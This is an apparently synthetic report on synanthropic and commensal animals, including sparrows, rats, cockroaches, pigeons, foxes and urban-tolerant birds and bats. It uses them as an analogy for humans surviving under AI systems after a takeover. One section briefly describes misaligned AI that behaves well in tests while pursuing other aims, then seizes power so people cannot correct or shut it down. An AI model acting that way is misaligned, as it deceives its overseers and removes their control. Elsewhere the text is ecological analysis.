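# Synanthropic species, and whether humans could live as commensals in a world transformed by AI

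## What synanthropic species are and why they are compared with humans under AI

The house sparrow (*Passer domesticus*) is a small seed-eating bird that often nests in roofs, eaves and walls. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* (Hanson, Mathews and colleagues, 2020) reports that it lives on every continent except Antarctica, and that in cities above the Arctic Circle it stays almost entirely near people. It eats grain that people grow, store and spill, and in towns it eats their refuse. Biologists call wild species like this synanthropic, from the Greek for "together" and "human", because they live in and benefit from human-made environments without people keeping them there on purpose. The species whose activity creates the environment is the host. Any food, shelter, warmth or safety that the host provides unintentionally, such as spilled grain or a gap under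 the eaves, is a subsidy.

People carried the sparrow to much of its present range. Hanson and colleagues count more than 250 recorded introductions and translocations, some of them accidental. The first successful deliberate introduction was in New York City in 1851. Colonial societies made many of the others, either for cultural reasons or in failed attempts to control pests. Once released, though, the birds fed and bred without anyone's help.

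House sparrows began living with people about 10,000 years ago, when farming arose in the Middle East. One subspecies, *bactrianus*, apparently still lives as sparrows did before that. It breeds in Central Asia in scrub and grassland, often far from houses, eats wild grass seed and migrates south in autumn. *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows* (Riyahi, Hammer and colleagues, 2013) compared the outlines of 101 sparrow skulls from Iran, 12 of them from *bactrianus* and the rest from four subspecies that live with people. The birds that live with people had sturdier faces and larger, more pointed beaks, and the difference remained after the researchers corrected for overall size. They interpreted the difference as an adaptation to cultivated cereals, whose seeds are larger than wild ones and stay attached to a tough stalk. The differences are subtle and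 the sample of wild birds is small, but the result is what one would expect if living off a host for thousands of generations reshapes an animal.

### Using, depending, parasitising and being kept

American black bears that raid dustbins use human places opportunistically. They take the food when it is there, but their population does not need it.

Dependence is a stronger relation. A population depends on people if it would die out or shrink badly without their resources. Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, make dependence one of two conditions for calling a population "human-commensal". The word "commensal" comes from the Latin for sharing a table. In ecology, it describes an organism that benefits from a host while doing it little good or harm. Fawthrop and colleagues count gains and harms only in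 fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, and require the animal's gain to be much larger than any effect on humans.

That last requirement is hard to check. Rats and mice eat crops and carry disease, while feral cats carry one disease but kill rodents that carry others. Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues (2016), in *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, concluded that nobody can currently add up such effects, and proposed defining these animals by their dependence alone.

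An animal can also live among people without depending on them. Kestrels roost in buildings but, according to Hulme-Beaman and colleagues, do not need them. A single resource can be enough to make a population dependent. Barn swallows probably take no food from people, yet Fawthrop and colleagues class some of their populations as human-commensal because they rely on buildings for nest sites.

Parasites that live on the human body also depend on people, but they depend on flesh or hair rather than on anything people have built. Fawthrop and colleagues therefore exclude the body from the resources that count. The bed bug is hard to classify under this rule because it shelters in bedrooms but drinks blood. Their paper separates commensalism from parasitism, yet it cites the bed bug as an example of a human-commensal.

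In domestication as ordinarily understood, the human hosts decide to keep animals or plants, protect them, and choose which ones breed. Fawthrop and colleagues suggest that early domestication may have looked much like commensalism, and that commensals differ from domesticated species because people did not go on to breed them selectively.

### Two axes

Fawthrop and colleagues' second condition is that a human-commensal population must differ genetically from the ancestral population that did not live with people. They plot this difference against reliance on human resources, which ranges from no contact to full dependence. Human-commensals occupy the corner where both are high. A much larger region holds populations that merely associate with people to some degree.

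The house sparrow is their example of a species that has reached that corner. The genetic difference need not be large. Riyahi and colleagues note that the sparrow subspecies, including *bactrianus*, are nearly identical at neutral genetic markers, which are stretches of DNA that selection does not affect. For Fawthrop and colleagues, a change in a single gene can be enough if it helps the animal live with people. Their list of adaptations includes better digestion of starch.

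Some blackbird populations (*Turdus merula*) sit lower on the dependence axis. They moved into towns fairly recently and have partly stopped migrating, perhaps because they can find food there through the winter. If they stay in towns all year, they will breed less with migratory blackbirds and may diverge from them, so Fawthrop and colleagues regard them as candidates for future commensals. Fawthrop and colleagues mention the black bear only as an opportunist and do not plot it. It belongs near the bottom of the dependence axis, and nothing suggests that eating from bins has changed its genes.

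These categories apply to populations rather than species. Tree sparrows live closely with people in East Asia but have little to do with them in western Europe, so there is no good answer to whether the species as a whole is commensal. Populations also don't all progress through the categories in the chart. Fawthrop and colleagues warn that a synanthropic population may never become dependent on humans.

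Almost no populations on the chart currently combine high dependence with little genetic difference. A population reaches this state if its surroundings change faster than it can evolve. Fawthrop and colleagues expect more populations to do so as human activity spreads.

Researchers define "synanthropic" differently. Fawthrop and colleagues reserve it for populations that benefit from human places without depending on them. Older usage is looser, and Hulme-Beaman and colleagues note that it can cover both species that cannot live without people and species that barely benefit from them. This report uses the broad sense for convenience, so "synanthropic" includes both bears that feed from bins and sparrows that nest in eaves. When applied to animals that live with humans, "commensal" means that the population depends on human resources to persist.

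### Pigeons, bed bugs and the edge of domestication

Feral pigeons are hard to classify under these definitions because they live as synanthropes but descend from domestic birds. People bred their ancestors to eat, to carry messages and to show, and the birds that escaped settled on ledges and in squares. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, say that every definition of "synanthrope" they have found stresses that the organism is wild or undomesticated, so a strict reader could exclude the pigeon. Fawthrop and colleagues use city pigeons as an example of commensals despite their domestic ancestry. That seems right when asking how a population persists, since nobody now decides which street pigeons breed and the birds live on what people drop.

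A more radical proposal would remove the distinction altogether. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made niche. On their account, a population is domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside that niche. Individuals may stray outside, but deaths there outnumber births. It does not matter whether people want or control the population. They have a fair case against using control as the criterion, since by their figures 76 to 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and few people would call those dogs wild. They instead sort populations by how much human disturbance (change that people cause in an environment) each one tolerates or needs.

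| Category | Where its populations thrive | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate recluse | Where human disturbance is absent | Wolves in northern Canada |
| Human avoider | Where disturbance is rare | Some African wildcats |
| Human tolerant | Where disturbance is occasional | Coyotes |
| Human exploiter | Where disturbance is ongoing, though they would persist without it | Red foxes, horses |
| Obligate synanthrope, or "domestic" | Only where disturbance is ongoing | House sparrows, bed bugs, most house cats |

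Lord and colleagues also redefine "feral". They use it only for populations that have evolved to no longer need people, such as the Australian dingo, and think it is wrong to call barn cats feral. By this reasoning, a street pigeon would still be domestic, not feral, if it could not survive without a city.

Eben Gering, an evolutionary biologist at Nova Southeastern University, objected that Lord and colleagues are "defining domestic as obligately synanthropic, which is already a definition that exists" (quoted in Brookshire 2025, *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common*). He added that calling bed bugs domestic would make the existing literature very confusing. Kathryn Lord replied that equating the two terms is the whole point, because it removes human intentions and leaves the evolutionary process.

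That answer does not meet an objection Kohl (2025) raises in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*. A population can become unable to live without people, without having evolved, because people have destroyed its habitat. Lord and colleagues accept this. They say that western honey bees, which nest in hollow trees and in buildings, would become obligate synanthropes if their native habitat vanished and they could use no other. It is hard to see how this is domestication if domestication is an evolutionary process. Kohl also asks why body lice, which need clothes, should count as domestic when head lice, which need hair, do not.

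Another proposal, *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025), defines domestication as heritable change that results from interactions with humans, which would include the change in the sparrow's beak. Spengler and Oliveira concede that critics are largely right that this definition removes the distinction between domesticated and synanthropic species.

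Lord and colleagues have identified a real and important property, but Gering is right that it already had a name. Extending "domestic" to cover it also leaves no plain word for populations that a host keeps because it wants them. Losing that word would be a serious problem for the comparison with AI, so it is better to keep the ordinary meaning of "domesticated".

### Humans in the sparrow's position

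Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing out the systems' aims line by line. This can produce a misaligned system, one that behaves well in tests while pursuing something its developers did not intend. If misaligned systems became capable enough, they might seize effectively all power, including control of industry and armed force, so that people could no longer correct them or switch them off. Researchers call this an AI takeover and disagree about how likely it is. The comparison with synanthropic species starts from the assumption that a takeover has happened.

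The question is whether humans could live in a world that AI systems run for their own ends, as sparrows live in towns. The AI systems would be the host, and humans would live on subsidies, perhaps waste heat or buildings and land that the machines had no use for. Whether any such subsidies would exist is a large, separate question.

Humans in that position would at first be commensals only in the older, looser sense of an organism that gains from a host which is little helped or harmed. They would not meet the fuller definition used by Fawthrop and colleagues, because they would be genetically the same people as before. If they could still farm and find clean water by themselves, they would resemble the black bear, which takes what is useful but can live without it. If AI systems had changed the land so much that people could no longer feed themselves from it, they would be in the nearly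 empty part of the chart, dependent but genetically unchanged. They would have become dependent by losing their old habitat, as Kohl describes.

A population can survive under a powerful host because nobody bothers to remove it, or because the host has decided to let it live. For example, sparrows usually stay in a warehouse roof because nobody has enough reason to clear them out, whereas some rare island species survive because conservationists hold back the invasive predators that would otherwise wipe them out.

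AI systems would spare humans only if they gave human survival at least a little weight. They could overlook humans without any goodwill, as long as their activity left people something to live on and removing people was more trouble than it was worth. A spared population is safe for as long as its host wants to spare it and is able to. An overlooked population can lose what it lives on through changes that have nothing to do with it. Hanson and colleagues, for example, list more efficient grain harvesting and new building methods among the suggested causes of the house sparrow's decline since the 1970s. Rats, sparrows and pigeons are evidence about being overlooked, which is not a reason to expect humans to be spared in the way that animals in zoos and nature reserves are, and the reverse is also true.

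## How rats, pigeons, crows, cockroaches and foxes live off human settlement

Human settlements offer wild animals four main subsidies: food, shelter, warmth, and some relief from predators and hunters.

Food is the easiest to measure. According to figures Hulme-Beaman and colleagues collected, each person in New York City drops about 2.6 kg of food in the streets every year and throws away at least another 50 kg at home. Nobody knows how much of it animals eat. City waste is also available all year, whereas wild food is seasonal. In years when beeches and oaks produce few nuts, rodents have little of that crop left by January. The food supply changes even more sharply on farms than in woods. A harvest strips a field within days and moves the grain into a barn, where resident mice must suddenly compete with newcomers.

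Shelter is any place where an animal can nest, rest or hide, such as a sewer, a roof space or the ground under a shed. *A Mixed Methods Approach to Exploring the Relationship between Norway Rat Abundance and Features of the Urban Environment*, a study of inner-city Vancouver, explains that brown rats need both food and suitable hiding places before they can infest a site.

Warmth matters most to animals from hot climates, because heated buildings let them live through winters that would kill them outdoors. According to Hulme-Beaman and colleagues, black rats survive in northern Europe only because they can live in houses.

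Towns may also be safer than the countryside, since people seldom shoot in them and some large predators stay away. There is less evidence for this benefit, and towns have their own dangers, including cats, traffic and poison. In *Variation in brown rat cranial shape shows directional selection over 120 years*, Puckett, Sherratt and colleagues (2020) list both release from predators and exposure to new ones among the effects of cities on wildlife.

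### Black rats and brown rats

Two species of rat have spread around the world with people. The black rat (*Rattus rattus*) is smaller and climbs well. The brown rat (*Rattus norvegicus*) is more aggressive and prefers to live in or near the ground. It shelters in sewers, landfills and abandoned buildings, and eats refuse.

Aplin and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Geographic Origins of Commensalism and Complex Dispersal History of Black Rats*, compared DNA from across the species' range and concluded that black rats began living with people independently in widely separated regions. The lineage that reached Europe came from South Asia. Yu, Jamieson and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions*, report that the earliest large collections of black rat bones in settlements come from the Indus Valley and Mesopotamia, from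 about 4,000 years ago. Black rats reached the western Mediterranean towards the end of the first millennium BCE and then spread north with the Romans.

Archaeologists find black rat bones throughout the Roman Empire but rarely beyond its northern border. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the rats relied on the Roman economy, which moved goods in bulk between dense towns by road, river and sea. Black rats became scarce in much of Europe after the western empire broke up, and reappeared at northern trading towns in the ninth and tenth centuries. Ancient genomes show that a different population had replaced the Roman rats in temperate Europe by the medieval period, so the species probably colonised the region twice.

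The brown rat's early history is much less clear. The species came from somewhere in eastern Asia. *The origins of the domesticate brown rat (Rattus norvegicus)* (Hulme-Beaman, Orton and Cucchi, 2021) describes bones from refuse heaps in central or northern China that are 7,000 to 9,000 years old. The next securely dated evidence of brown rats living with people comes from an eighteenth-century shipwreck off Corsica. The history is unclear partly because brown rats burrow, so a rat that died in 1850 can end up in a layer of soil from 1700.

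Guiry, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *The ratting of North America*, avoided this problem by examining rat bones from seven ships that sank between 1559 and 1760, since rats can't burrow into a wreck on the seabed. Only the last to sink, the French ship *Le Machault*, contained the remains of a brown rat. Bones from sites on land suggest that the species may have arrived in North America a few decades earlier.

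Brown rats then took over quickly. The researchers used proteins in the bones to identify 260 rats from 32 sites, including the wrecks. Black rats were the main or only species for about 200 years, then nearly vanished from the coastal towns within a few decades. Only two of the 108 specimens from after 1800 were black rats. Black rats did survive in some places, and many deposits are imprecisely dated, but the change is too large to be an accident of which bones were dug up.

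Black rats disappeared even though the plant-rich part of their diet probably remained available. Guiry and colleagues measured isotopes of nitrogen, which are forms of the element with different masses, in the rats' bones. Animals that eat more meat and other animal products build up more of the heavier form. Brown rats had more of it than black rats, both where the species lived together and where they lived apart, so each species seems to have preferred somewhat different food. Brown rats may have taken the protein-rich scraps that black rats needed to breed well. They may also have driven black rats from nest sites, or killed them. The isotope data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In any case, black rats had lived on human waste for thousands of years and still lost most of their place in these towns to another animal that lived off people.

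Denser settlement gives brown rats a better diet. Guiry and Buckley (2018), in *Urban rats have less variable, higher protein diets*, made the same kind of measurement on the bones of 86 rats that lived in or near Toronto between 1790 and 1890. Town rats ate more animal protein than country rats, and apparently more than local raccoons. Their diets were also much more alike. On a plot of carbon against nitrogen isotopes, the country rats covered more than four times the area that the town rats did. Town rats always had the same rich scraps to eat, while country rats apparently had to forage for whatever they could find, since some ate mostly plants and others ate a good deal of meat.

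Jonathan Auerbach, then a doctoral student in statistics at Columbia University, estimated that New York has about two million rats, or one for every four people, rather than the one per person (about eight million) of popular story. In his analysis, published in *Significance*, he estimated that rats lived on 40,500 of the city's lots. *Are there as many rats as people in New York City?* (2014) explains that he assumed one colony of 40 to 50 rats on each of these lots. He regarded even the two million figure as generous.

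The litter figures make this number plausible. Eight million people who each drop 2.6 kg of food a year leave about 21,000 tonnes in the streets. For two million rats, that is about 28 g each per day, roughly what an adult brown rat eats. Street cleaners and other animals take much of it, but there is about 20 times as much household waste.

### German cockroaches

The German cockroach (*Blattella germanica*) depends on buildings more completely than either rat does. It lives in kitchens, bathrooms and other warm, damp rooms, where it hides in cracks by day and comes out at night to eat crumbs, grease and almost anything else organic. It occurs indoors all over the world but has no known wild population.

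Europeans first described the German cockroach in the eighteenth century, but it has no close relatives in Europe, so its origin was a puzzle. *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (Tang, Vargo and colleagues, 2024) compared the DNA of 281 German cockroaches from 17 countries with that of related insects. The closest match was the Asian cockroach (*Blattella asahinai*), which is native to the lands around the Bay of Bengal and also lives in farmland. In one mitochondrial gene, the two species differed at only 9 of 1,536 positions, while other relatives differed from the German cockroach at more than 80.

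Tang and colleagues estimate that the German cockroach split from the Asian cockroach about 2,100 years ago, probably when some of the insects moved into settlements in India or Myanmar. One branch spread west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, and another east about 390 years ago. The species entered Europe about 270 years ago, which fits the earliest written records there. The researchers link the western spread to the trade and armies of the Islamic caliphates, and the eastern spread to European colonial trade. The dates match those periods, but they come from models of how the populations separated and do not show who carried the insects.

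The link to human transport in general is stronger. Tang and colleagues found that cockroaches in Singapore and Australia are genetically closer to those in America than to those in nearby Indonesia. If the insects had spread over land by themselves, neighbouring populations should be the most alike.

Technology then removed two barriers to the German cockroach's spread. The species tolerates cold poorly, and many died on long voyages. Steam engines shortened the journeys, while plumbing and indoor heating, which people installed for themselves, made buildings in cold countries habitable for cockroaches too. Most of the species' worldwide spread took place between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

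Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *On the species status of Blattella germanica and Blattella asahinai*, compared the anatomy and DNA of similar cockroaches and reclassified the Asian cockroach as a subspecies of the German one. If they are right, the cockroaches that live in fields and those that cannot live without buildings belong to the same species.

### Pigeons, crows and foxes

Pigeons needed to change very little to live in cities. Their wild ancestor, the rock dove, nests on ledges in sea cliffs and caves and feeds on seeds in open country. A window sill or bridge girder works as a ledge, and a paved square works as open ground with food on it. Domestication also helped, since it brought the birds into towns, and those that escaped came from stock that had long lived near people.

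Many seed-eating birds must find insects for their chicks, which ties breeding to the warmer months. Pigeons instead feed newly hatched chicks crop milk, a fatty, protein-rich substance produced in the lining of the throat pouch where they store food. Adults can make it on a diet of grain and bread, so where people drop food all year, pigeons can breed in almost any month.

Ecological filtering is the process by which a species' traits determine whether it can live in an environment. Fawthrop and colleagues expect it to favour animals whose inherited traits already suit human places, along with animals that can easily change their behaviour. Pigeons moved in mainly because of their inherited traits, and crows and foxes mainly because their behaviour is flexible.

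Crows eat insects, carrion, eggs, grain and refuse, so they can find many kinds of food in a town. They usually nest in trees rather than buildings, and can use those in streets and parks. They also learn quickly. In parts of Japan, carrion crows place walnuts on roads and wait for cars to crack them. Cars have existed for little more than a century, too short a time for crows to have inherited a habit specific to them, but a young crow can inherit a general readiness to try things out and to watch what other crows do.

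Red foxes became common in London and other cities in southern England from about the 1930s, as builders covered the surrounding countryside with low-density suburbs. The large gardens gave foxes cover by day and places to dig dens, often under sheds. Urban foxes eat scraps and food that people put out for them, as well as rodents, birds, earthworms and fruit. A fox can do well in a suburb by extending its existing foraging habits to dustbins and lawns, and by learning when people are about. Red foxes don't need suburbs to survive, though, and still live in forests, farmland and tundra.

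### Evolving and learning

The German cockroach has had about 2,100 years to adapt to life indoors, with several generations each year, and it can no longer live anywhere else. Foxes moved into suburbs within a few decades, too quickly for the move to have required much genetic change, though some may have occurred since.

Tang and colleagues used DNA markers to estimate when the cockroach's ancestors separated from the Asian cockroach, but left the question of which genes allow it to live indoors for future work. The evidence for genetic adaptation is mostly that the insect lives only in buildings, while its closest relative also thrives outside them.

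Fawthrop and colleagues describe learning as a stage that genetic adaptation can follow. A new human environment, such as a small farm, may at first be similar enough to the old one that flexible individuals can use it without genetic change. If later generations stay, and their surroundings become less like the wild, selection begins to favour animals better suited to living there. The house mouse subspecies that have lived with people longest do better on problem-solving tasks than those with a shorter history, which suggests that the ability to learn can also evolve.

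Brown rats are a good test because they are clever, breed fast and have lived in cities for centuries. Puckett and colleagues measured the skulls of 62 adult rats from Manhattan, some caught in the 1890s and the rest in the 2010s, roughly 370 rat generations later. They predicted shorter rows of cheek teeth, because people's leftovers had become softer, and shorter noses, because cities are warm and a short nose loses heat more easily. The tooth rows did become shorter, but the noses became longer, which biologists usually associate with cold.

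A statistical test suggested that random genetic drift could not account for the change in the skull, but it did not directly rule out the possibility that the skull changed because bones grow differently in different conditions. Puckett and colleagues cite an experiment in which laboratory mice fed soft food developed differently shaped jaws from those fed hard pellets. Rats raised on soft leftovers might therefore have somewhat different skulls even if their genes had stayed the same.

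*Genetic Adaptation in New York City Rats* (Harpak, Garud and colleagues, 2020) searched the genomes of 29 Manhattan rats for signs of natural selection. When a useful variant spreads rapidly through a population, it carries neighbouring DNA with it, so many animals end up sharing a long, nearly identical stretch. The study found candidate stretches near genes involved in diet, metabolism, the nervous system and movement. Nine rats from north-east China, where the species may have originated, usually varied more at the same places, so much of the selection probably happened after the two populations separated.

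These candidate adaptations are unconfirmed. The team had no rural American rats for comparison, so the changes could have arisen on farms or ships rather than in cities. It also could not reliably model how the genomes would look without selection, so it picked out the most extreme regions instead. Together, the two studies make it likely that city rats have evolved, but they do not show that rats had to evolve to live in cities.

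Roughly 370 generations separated the two sets of Manhattan rats, a span of about 120 years. The same number of human generations would take around 10,000 years, so if people ever had to live around a new host, they would have to do it as crows and foxes do, by changing their behaviour.

### Why human places suit other animals

The five animals have little in common biologically, but most of their needs overlap with human needs, which makes much of a settlement useful to them. People want buildings that are dry, sheltered and warm in winter. They bring in clean water and large amounts of energy-rich food, and they store more than they eat. Rats, crows and foxes are omnivores, as humans are, so they can digest most of what people discard. Cockroaches and black rats come from warm regions, and heated buildings are warm enough for them.

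This explanation works best for food and less well for shelter. Pigeons can sleep on window ledges only because buildings happen to resemble cliffs, and people don't need ledges to sleep on. Sewers suit brown rats because the rats burrow, a habit people don't share.

Cockroaches share our need for water and like our food, but they prefer darkness and tight cracks, and they do best at around 30 °C, which is hotter than most people keep a room. They find these conditions behind refrigerators and beside hot pipes, where the heat is a by-product of machines. According to *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), only about 30 of some 4,500 known cockroach species are closely associated with people. Most of the others also like warmth, so similar needs cannot be the whole explanation for why some species live with us.

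The comparison with AI therefore has to distinguish resources that are available because the host needs them too from by-products that happen to be useful. An AI host would not eat, drink or need a place to sleep, so humans would lack the most dependable source of resources for rats and crows. They would have to rely on by-products that happened to suit them, as ledges suit pigeons and the warm space behind a refrigerator suits cockroaches.

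## Which species adapt to cities and how many do not

Rats, pigeons, crows, cockroaches and foxes are familiar because they adapted well to cities. Most other species that lived on the same land before people built on it did less well.

*A global analysis of the impacts of urbanization* (Aronson, La Sorte and colleagues, 2014) compiled lists of the birds in 54 cities and the plants growing wild in 110. The bird lists included 2,041 of the world's 10,052 bird species, or about 20 per cent. The plant lists included about 5 per cent of vascular plant species, a group that includes trees, grasses and ferns but not mosses. Very few species occurred in almost every city. Rock pigeons lived in 51 of the 54 cities, house sparrows in 48, starlings in 44 and barn swallows in 43.

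Their best-known result is that cities have only 8 per cent of the native bird species density and 25 per cent of the native plant species density expected without urbanisation. Density means the number of species per square kilometre, so a city of 200 km² with 100 bird species has a density of 0.5, which was the median for birds. To estimate the density without a city, the team counted the bird species whose mapped ranges covered a large grid cell around the city centre, then divided by the cell's area. For plants, they used a published model of how many species each region supports. The 8 per cent is the median across cities and in fact covers all birds, because exotic birds were too few to be worth separating.

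The study compared a modern count with an estimate from maps rather than with an earlier survey of the same ground, so its result does not mean that 92 per cent of bird species have died out, worldwide or in the cities studied. Species density also falls as area grows, since a city twice as large has fewer than twice as many species.

The percentages are also doubtful. If 0.5 species per km² were 8 per cent of the normal density, the normal density would be about 6 per km², and a grid cell of 3,091 km² would contain more than 19,000 bird species, nearly twice as many as exist. The same calculation for plants gives about 160,000 species in one cell. Medians don't have to divide exactly, but these discrepancies are far too large for that to explain. The published percentages do not seem to follow from the method the paper describes, so the case that success is rare should not rest on them.

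Comparing the same species inside and outside cities gives better evidence. *Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* (Sayol, Sol and Pigot, 2020) compared bird counts in 27 cities with counts in nearby wild habitat, making 1,036 comparisons, each for one species in one city. The species was more common in the city in only 35 per cent of them, according to a review, *The Biological Deserts Fallacy* (Spotswood, Beller and colleagues, 2021). The review also cites a study of 529 bird species, of which 27 per cent occurred only outside cities and 12 per cent only inside. In another global study, the share of bird species lost to urbanisation ranged from 19.5 to 76.5 per cent and was highest in the most built-up places.

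Fewer mammal species have moved into towns. Santini, González-Suárez and colleagues (2018) searched the literature for *One strategy does not fit all* and found 190 species that regularly use towns, about 3.4 per cent of all mammals, though some only visit to feed. This figure understates the chance that a mammal species would adapt if its habitat became a city, because many species live far from any city, in places such as remote tropical forest.

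### Ecological filtering

Ecological filtering starts with all the species in the region around a city. Building removes some places to nest and feed, creates others, and brings traffic, noise and cats. Ground-nesting birds may lose every safe site, while ledge-nesting birds gain thousands.

Filtering changes the mix of species in a city without changing the species themselves. Santini and colleagues interpret their results as filtering, since the mammals that succeeded mostly seem to have had useful traits already. Manhattan's rats, however, may have changed through natural selection.

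The species in a city depend partly on which ones can reach it. When Aronson and colleagues grouped cities by their bird lists, about 98 per cent grouped with other cities from the same major region of the world. Cities share a few birds, such as the pigeon, but most of their species are local.

Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015), in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, recorded which of 90 bird species occurred in 93 parks, cemeteries and other green spaces in Oslo, and compared the results with surveys of forest and farmland outside the city. Species that were widespread outside the city were usually widespread inside it too. This suggests that some species are common in cities partly because many individuals live nearby and can move in, and not because they are especially suited to city life.

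However, abundance nearby did not make up for a lack of suitable habitat. Coniferous forest covers much of the land around Oslo, but birds that bred mainly in it occurred on average in 4 per cent of the urban sites, compared with 37 per cent for farmland birds.

### How researchers score urban tolerance

Urban tolerance is how common a species is in urban areas compared with the rest of its range. The simplest way to score it is to read descriptions of each species' habitat and label the species urban or non-urban. A bird that sometimes nests in suburbs then gets the same label as one that is abundant in city squares.

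Sayol and colleagues took the logarithm of a species' abundance in the city and subtracted the logarithm of its abundance in nearby wild habitat. A species scores zero if it is equally common in both places and above zero if it is more common in the city. Logarithms make the scale symmetrical, so a bird ten times as common in the city is as far above zero as a bird one-tenth as common there is below it.

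Other scores use artificial light at night as a stand-in for urbanisation. One of them, the Urban Association Index, averages the brightness of the places in cities where birdwatchers have reported a species.

*Ecological and life history traits predict urban tolerance in North American birds* (Fanelli, Bonier and Martin, 2026) uses a score that combines two comparisons. The first compares a species' abundance in the urban parts of its breeding range with its abundance in the rest of that range. The second compares the brightness of artificial light in places where the species lives with the brightness in parts of its range where it is absent. The abundance figures come from eBird, a database of sightings that birdwatchers submit.

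These methods can rank the same birds differently. *Life history and nesting traits reflect urban tolerance in coastal birds* (Jennings, Garrison and Francis, 2025) compared the urban/non-urban labels, the Urban Association Index and the combined score for the 180 species that had all three. The correlations were statistically significant but moderate to weak. Fanelli and colleagues cite their significance as support for treating the scores as comparable, but because the correlations are not strong, the traits that appear to matter may well depend on which score a study uses.

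A high score also doesn't show that a species breeds well in cities. Spotswood and colleagues describe kestrels in Vienna, which nest more densely in the centre than in the suburbs but raise fewer young in the centre, where there are plenty of nest sites but too little prey. Ecologists call a place that attracts animals but leaves them worse off an ecological trap.

### The traits of tolerant birds and bats

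Fanelli and colleagues looked for traits that predict tolerance in 431 bird species that breed in the United States and Canada. The traits were body mass, maximum lifespan, eggs laid per year, diet, migration, breeding habitat, the size of the breeding range, and how much temperature and rainfall vary across that range. They fitted statistical models with every combination of these traits and ranked them by how well they explained the tolerance scores without including unnecessary traits. Because birds in the same family tend to be alike, the models accounted for family, and a further check with a full evolutionary tree gave similar results.

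Tolerant species were smaller, longer-lived and less migratory, and had larger ranges with more variable rainfall. Breeding habitat made the largest difference. Birds that breed in several kinds of habitat had an average tolerance score of 1.67, compared with 1.13 for grassland birds and 1.01 for birds of the boreal forest, the northern conifer belt. Birds that stay in one place all year scored 1.50 and migrants 1.21. An increase of one standard deviation in body mass, a typical difference between species, lowered the score by only about 0.12.

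None of the best models included yearly egg output or temperature variability. The absence of temperature variability counts slightly against the idea that broad climate tolerance prepares birds for cities, since cities are hotter than their surroundings. The researchers suggest that birds used to variable rainfall are more flexible about food and water.

These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect could partly run the other way. Blackbirds that moved into European towns migrated less afterwards, so staying put can be a result of city life as well as a trait that helps birds adapt to it. A bird species may also have a larger range because it can live in cities.

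Jung and Threlfall (2018), in *Trait-dependent tolerance of bats to urbanization*, combined 87 studies of 180 species of insect-eating bats, and could compare urban with non-urban areas directly for 116 of the species. On average, the odds of finding bats in urban habitat were about 34 per cent of the non-urban odds (a log odds ratio of −1.07, and e^−1.07 ≈ 0.34). This is a reduction of about two-thirds, which they misreport as a 34 per cent reduction in the use of urban habitat. The average became much less certain when they allowed for both relatedness and continent, because species varied so much. Only five species clearly favoured cities.

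Bats with long, narrow wings did better. Such wings allow fast flight in the open, which probably helps when food is scattered between parks, ponds and street lamps. Bats that roost in several kinds of natural site also did better than those that need one kind. The researchers then used these traits to predict which bats in a second set of species would tolerate cities. Outside Africa, they correctly classed between 42 and 83 per cent of these bats as tolerant, depending on the continent. However, the second set contained only bats recorded in cities, so the test could not show how often the traits would wrongly predict success for bats that avoid cities.

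Jennings and colleagues studied 800 species of coastal birds, which earlier work had mostly neglected in favour of songbirds. Nest height was the most consistent predictor of urban tolerance. Birds that nest in trees or on cliffs and buildings were more tolerant than birds that nest on the ground, where people and predators disturb them. The pattern appeared with all three tolerance scores, but the result for the combined score was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

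### Why the studies disagree

The findings on body size, brain size and breeding rate conflict.

| Study | Animals | Body size of tolerant species | Brain size | Breeding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli and colleagues | North American birds | Smaller | No test | No link with eggs per year |
| Jennings and colleagues | Coastal birds | Little effect | No test | Larger clutches and more lifetime broods, on one score of three |
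| Sayol and colleagues | Birds in 27 cities | Used only to adjust brain size | Larger, if the species has few lifetime broods | More lifetime broods, if the brain is small |
| Jung and Threlfall | Insect-eating bats | Shorter forearms but heavier | No test | No test |
| Santini and colleagues | Mammals | Larger in several orders | Larger in some orders | Larger litters |

Findings on body size conflict partly because the models include different variables. Large birds tend to live longer, and in the North American study tolerance was higher in long-lived birds but lower in large ones. A model that leaves out lifespan mixes the two effects. Based on the estimates from Fanelli and colleagues, this omission would shrink the apparent effect of size from about −0.12 to roughly −0.06. Jennings and colleagues tested body mass without lifespan, which may be one reason they found so little effect.

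Different groups also benefit from different body sizes. A small bird needs less food and a smaller territory, so it can live in a fragment of habitat. A bat that is heavy for its length tends to fly fast. Among mammals, the carnivores and hoofed animals that visit towns are larger than their relatives that don't, probably because large animals travel further. Visiting a town requires different traits from living in one. A leopard, for example, can enter an Indian suburb at night and leave before morning.

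"Breeding rate" covers several quantities. Suppose one bird lives for ten years and lays one brood of six eggs each year, while another lives for five years and lays three broods of two eggs each year. Both lay six eggs a year, so yearly output does not distinguish them. But the first has 10 broods in its lifetime and the second has 15, so losing one brood removes a smaller share of the second bird's lifetime breeding. A longer life also allows more broods, so the link with lifespan in North American birds is compatible with the benefit of having many broods that Sayol and colleagues found.

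That does not settle the matter, because longer-lived coastal birds were, if anything, slightly less tolerant. In coastal birds, clutch size and lifetime broods showed effects only on the Urban Association Index, which covered 791 of the species. The combined score, used in the North American study, covered just 128 and could easily have missed a modest effect. Among mammals, larger litters went with urban living in every order tested, but the evidence was weak for insectivores such as shrews and hedgehogs, for which the best model had no link between any trait and living in towns.

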